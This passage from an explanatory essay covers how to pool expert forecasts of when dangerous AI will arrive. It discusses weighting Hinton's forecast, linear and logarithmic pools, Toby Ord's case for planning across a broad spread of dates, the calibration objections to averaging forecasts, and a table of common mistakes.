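| 30% | 15.4% | 13.9% | 49% | 47% |
| 100% | 28% | 28% | 20% | 20% |

The two methods differ by at most two percentage points here because none of the inputs is close to 0 or 100%. The researcher would get a weight of 10% as one of ten equally trusted people. A weight of 30% is close to the one third they would get if the individual, the group and the base rate were weighted equally.

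Each weight implies a claim about how much more likely the researcher was to make the forecast if dangerous AI is coming by 2030 than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, moving from 10% to 11.8% implies that the forecast was 1.2 times as likely. Moving to 15.4% implies a ratio of 1.6, and adopting the full 28% implies 3.5. Calculating this ratio is a good check on a weight, because a listener may feel comfortable with a weight of 30% but less comfortable with the claim it implies.

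The logarithmic pool's result depends on how the listener groups the possible outcomes. The 13.9% comes from pooling two outcomes, arrival by 2030 and everything else. If the listener pools three periods (up to 2030, 2031 to 2049, and later), the same forecasts and the same 30% weight give 14.8% for the first. The linear pool gives 15.4% either way, which makes it easier to use when several people plan for different dates.

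The choice of group forecast matters much more than the weight. With the 2023 survey as the group forecast, raising Hinton's weight from 10% to 30% adds less than four percentage points to the listener's estimate. Replacing the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, at 2 to 3%, lowers the starting estimate from 10% to about 5%. Replacing it with Metaculus, at just over 50%, raises the starting estimate to about 28%, and then Hinton's forecast changes nothing at any weight. The listener's time is therefore better spent finding out which group forecast best fits the event than examining Hinton's credentials.

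The individual's figure is also uncertain. If Hinton had an easier event in mind than the listener does, his 28% could fall to 6% for the listener's event. With a weight of 30%, the pooled estimate is then 8.8%, so hearing from Hinton slightly lowers the listener's estimate for 2030.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should accept a wide spread of dates instead of trying to decide whether short or long timelines are right. He reasons that many clever, well-informed people disagree, and that among people of equal ability, anyone can expect the others to see more clearly about half the time. He adds that the experts' own distributions are already wide. In early 2026 Kokotajlo, one of the best-known believers in short timelines, had a median of 2030 but an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050.

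Ord suggests that a reasonable choice for a listener would be a mixture, or linear pool, of three 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The three medians were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped a good deal. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He gives about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives within five years, a little higher than the 15.4% in the worked example.

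He thinks a single year is a poor summary of a distribution like this, because listeners hear "four years" as "between three and five". Grouping the dates by American presidential term is clearer. Kokotajlo's distribution gave AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be unprepared almost two times in three.

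Ord warns officials not to treat uncertainty as a reason to pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them not to wait until the experts agree, because by then only the crudest responses may be left.

He recommends hedging by preparing for several dates at once. Governments and universities should do more about early arrival, when people will be least prepared. But he suspects people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects, such as founding a research field. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and a one in five chance that AI arrives first still leaves the book with about 80% of its expected value.

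With a weight of 30% on the individual, the linear pool gives 15% for arrival by 2030, 36% for 2031 to 2049 and 49% for later or never. If each doubling of spending on a period does the same amount of good, a planner should divide the money in those proportions. If early arrival is three times as important per unit of probability, because fewer people are preparing for it, the shares become 35%, 27% and 37%. The factor of three is invented, but the example shows that it can make sense to spend a third of the money on an outcome with a 15% chance.

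Some AI safety researchers accept the wide distribution of arrival dates but think most people should still work as if timelines are short. They argue that preparations for early arrival would still be useful if dangerous AI comes late, while slow projects would be worth little if it comes early. A better forecast would only partly settle this disagreement, because it is about what to do, not when AI will arrive.

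### Whether a wide forecast hides information

Statisticians have a more technical objection to mixing forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, say forecasts should aim to be as precise as possible while staying calibrated. They cite Stephen Hora's proof that a mixture of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

Averaging forecasts can hide most of what a better-informed forecaster knows. Suppose an event happens half the time. One forecaster knows only this and always says 50%, while a second has perfect information and says 100% or 0%. Both are calibrated. Their average is 75% when the event will happen and 25% when it won't, so events with a 75% average always happen. If staff at Anthropic can see evidence of faster progress that outsiders cannot, averaging their dates with everyone else's will have the same effect.

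But the proof applies to calibrated forecasters, and most people's intervals are too narrow. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, reports that Hora also showed that a linear pool can be better calibrated than its members when they are overconfident. Pooling widens the forecast, which offsets some of their overconfidence. If the overconfident experts closely agree, however, the pool can remain overconfident. AI researchers who share the same sources may agree this closely, so a pool of their forecasts may still be too narrow.

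Giving the second forecaster all the weight is right only if the listener can tell that this forecaster has perfect information, and people who merely think they have it will sound much the same. Some pools, such as the beta-transformed linear pool, correct their own width, but statisticians have to fit the correction to past results, and none exist for human-level AI. The objection is strongest for the next year or two, when insiders probably do know more, whereas nobody has inside information about 2050.

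### Common mistakes

The table below lists mistakes and how to spot them. The last column shows the error each one causes in the running example. Pooled figures in that column give the individual's forecast a weight of 30%.

| Mistake | Sign of it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Counting one view twice | Two named experts gave the same range in the same months, and each gets a full weight | Adding Bengio at another 30% gives 20.8% by 2030, not 15.4% |
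| Mixing events | A harder achievement comes out as more likely than an easier one | Up to 15.4% by 2030, where a like-for-like comparison might give 8.8% |
| Keeping years that have passed | The total still includes 2023 to 2026 | Hinton's own chance by 2030 is 39%, not 28% |
| Correcting twice for overconfidence | The listener reads a range as a 50% interval and then widens it as well | Hinton's own chance after 2049 is 53%, not 20% |
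| Averaging dates | The answer is a single year that none of the forecasters expected | Forecasts of 2032 and 2052 become a confident 2042 |
| Choosing weights after seeing the answer | The weight changes when the forecast does | Anything from 10% to 28% by 2030 |

Choosing the weights after seeing the forecasts is the hardest mistake to notice, because there is a respectable argument for almost any weight. A listener who already feels that the chance by 2030 should be 20% can get that result by giving Hinton a weight of 0.56 and citing his Nobel Prize as the reason. The remedy is to write down the weight before looking up the forecast. A listener who has already seen the forecast can imagine that the same researcher had said 2060 and check whether they would have chosen the same weight.
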